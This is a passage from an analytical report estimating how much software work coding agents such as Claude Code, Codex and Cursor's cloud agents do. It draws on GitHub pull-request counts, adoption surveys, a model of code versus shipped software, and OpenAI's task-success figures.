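A separate study, *Agentic Much?* (Robbes and colleagues, 2026), searched 128,018 established GitHub projects for traces of agents and estimated that 22% to 29% had adopted them by February 2026. This estimate covers any use of agents, so a project that tried one once could count as much as one that uses them every day.

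| Source | Finding | Does it separate cloud agents from local ones? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| JetBrains | Agents write 47% of the average developer's code | No | How much code each person writes, and whether it ships |
| Jellyfish | Agents have a part in 48% of pull requests at top adopters | Partly, through agents' accounts | Agents that commit under a developer's name |
| Amplifying | Agents mark 21% of sampled public pull requests | For most agents, but not for Claude Code | Private code and unmarked work |
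| *Agentic Much?* | 22% to 29% of established projects use agents | No | How much of each project's work agents do |
| *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* | Autonomous agents add to output | Yes | Cursor's cloud agents, and most software inside companies |

Amplifying's sample suggests that visible cloud agents opened at least about 5% of public pull requests, and not much more than 20%. Agents other than Claude Code opened a little under 2% of the pull requests in the sample, or about 5% after adding the Codex work that the sample seems to have missed. Claude Code can run in the cloud or on a laptop, and the mark it leaves on a pull request doesn't show which. The upper figure assumes that every Claude Code session ran in the cloud.

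None of these sources records whether the developer was away while the agent worked, which matters more than where it ran. Weekend activity gives some indirect evidence. In Amplifying's June snapshot, Claude Code opened 14% fewer pull requests per day at weekends than on weekdays. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, which covers May to October, shows no such drop for Claude Code, and the drop for Cursor's agents shrank from 24% to 11%. This could mean that more agents are running on schedules or in response to events, or that more people are using them for hobby projects.

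### Claude Code, Codex and Cursor

The change Truell predicted could happen in a different form from the one he described. The table shows how many marked pull requests the main agents open each week on public GitHub. The June column is the sum of Amplifying's daily averages for five weekdays and two weekend days.

| Agent | June 2026 | Late October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 373,000 | 1,600,000 | 4.3 times as many |
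| Codex (cloud service only) | 141,000 | 334,000 | 2.4 times |
| Cursor's cloud agents | 26,000 | 128,000 | 4.9 times |
| Jules | 55,000 | 27,000 | Halved |
| GitHub Copilot's agent | 27,000 | 13,000 | Halved |
| Devin | 9,000 | 9,000 | None |

The total more than tripled in four or five months, which is the best reason to think Truell might still be right by the pull request test. If it kept growing at that rate until late February, while everyone else opened the same number as before, agents' share of public pull requests would rise from 21% to about 47%. Starting from 30.1%, it would reach about 59%. Either would be a large increase for four months, but neither share would be a vast majority.

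Growth may also be slowing. Amplifying reports that Claude Code's weekly number fell 2% over the four weeks to late October, although Codex's rose 12% and Cursor's rose 20%. The top adopters in Jellyfish's data are closer to 80%, but to get there from 48%, their agents would have to open more than four times as many pull requests per human pull request as they do now. A few companies may manage it by February. Unattended agents also have to get the work right by themselves, and the best model on Cursor's own benchmark in November scored 63.7%.

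Cursor's share of the pull requests in the table rose from 10% to 25%, excluding Claude Code's because it is unknown where Claude Code ran. But the cloud agents' pull requests as a group only doubled while Claude Code's quadrupled, so the cloud agents' share of the total fell from 41% to 24%. Cursor's agents opened about 6% of the October total.

These counts favour Claude Code, which signs its work by default, and miss most of the work done in Cursor's editor, so the 6% doesn't measure Cursor's market share. Signatures don't fully explain Claude Code's apparent popularity, though, since JetBrains found that 39% of developers used it at work.

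If agents do take over most programming, the typical one may therefore be a Claude Code session that a developer started in a terminal on her own machine, with no virtual machine and no video. If she left it to work alone for hours, Truell could reasonably count it as a success for his idea of autonomy. It would be less of a success for his argument that agents need their own computers in the cloud, and for Cursor, which sells cloud agents.

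### From more code to finished software

The labour test is the hardest to pass, because a team can produce much more code without producing much more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. They chose people from the year before because many apparent non-users today are probably using AI privately. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* gives these combined gains from all three generations of tools:

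| Output | Multiple of the level without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every step, down to the 30% rise in releases mentioned earlier. Demirer, Musolff and Yang model this as the result of the human work left at each stage. If one stage produces A times as much and people put the same effort into the next stage, the next stage's output is multiplied by

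[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how much the next stage depends on what the previous one supplies, and σ measures how easily more of that supply can replace human effort. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited code eventually produces unlimited software, but if σ is below 1, human effort limits how much software can be produced, however much code there is.

They estimated σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the output of the next stage by 21%, and an infinite amount would raise it by only 26%. Once agents have doubled the code, almost all the remaining gains have to come from faster reviews and decisions.

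A real team would adjust, since developers who no longer type code can spend their time reviewing it, and agents such as Bugbot can do some of the reviewing. The estimates also cover tools used between 2022 and early 2026 and exclude Cursor's cloud agents, which together with Jules, Devin and similar tools made up less than 10% of autonomous agents' activity on public GitHub. Newer agents that test their own work may preserve more of the gain.

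The same researchers also looked at whether people were using the extra software by tracking new applications in Apple's and Google's app stores, the Chrome Web Store, and SourceForge, a download site. New applications multiplied in Apple's store and the Chrome store, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. A growing share of new applications had almost no users. The new applications may be worse, or people may not have found them yet.

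### Which tasks agents finish alone

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed figures on how much work agents complete by themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covers tasks that its own researchers gave to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these estimates of how often the agents succeeded without human intervention:

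| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If both rates kept rising linearly, they would reach about 59% and 48% in February. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise may not be due only to better agents. The percentages also exclude work the researchers chose to do themselves, which probably includes much of what agents do badly.

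Success varied even more by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. Truell starts with agents that write code and extends his argument to everything around it, but at OpenAI some of the surrounding work was easier to hand over than some of the coding.

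In November, OpenAI described a "Performance Factory" in which an alert about a slowdown in ChatGPT starts Codex agents in the cloud to look for the cause. The system subjects their diagnosis to a hostile review before anyone relies on it. This helps the case that agents could take on most of the labour of software development, because keeping software running is a large part of it. But the engineers who built the system call fixing the fault "the hard part".

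By some measures, agents already do most of the work at OpenAI. The company estimated in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, so agents did 76% of the work, counted in hours. The evaluation group METR found reason to expect further progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

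But hours are a poor way to compare agents with people. Four agents that try the same task and fail would count as four times as much labour as one, and a model that became twice as fast would seem to do half as much. A better measure is how much human work the agents replace. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means a team of six with agents is worth as much as a team of ten without them, so the agents do about 40% of the work. The question was hypothetical, but these researchers are among the heaviest users of agents, with median use of $2,400 a day at list prices.

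The September report also found that people stepped in at least once on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents produced, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that humans are "still central to AI development".

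Humans still do most of the review at most of the companies that Jellyfish studied. At the median company, only 0.7% of merged pull requests were reviewed by AI but not by a human, and the group of leading adopters started at 3.5%. Those figures exclude changes that nobody reviewed, and the company that He and colleagues followed had cut human review much further. But agents are unlikely to be doing 80% of the labour by February 2027 where people still read most of the changes, decide what to build and step in when an agent goes wrong.
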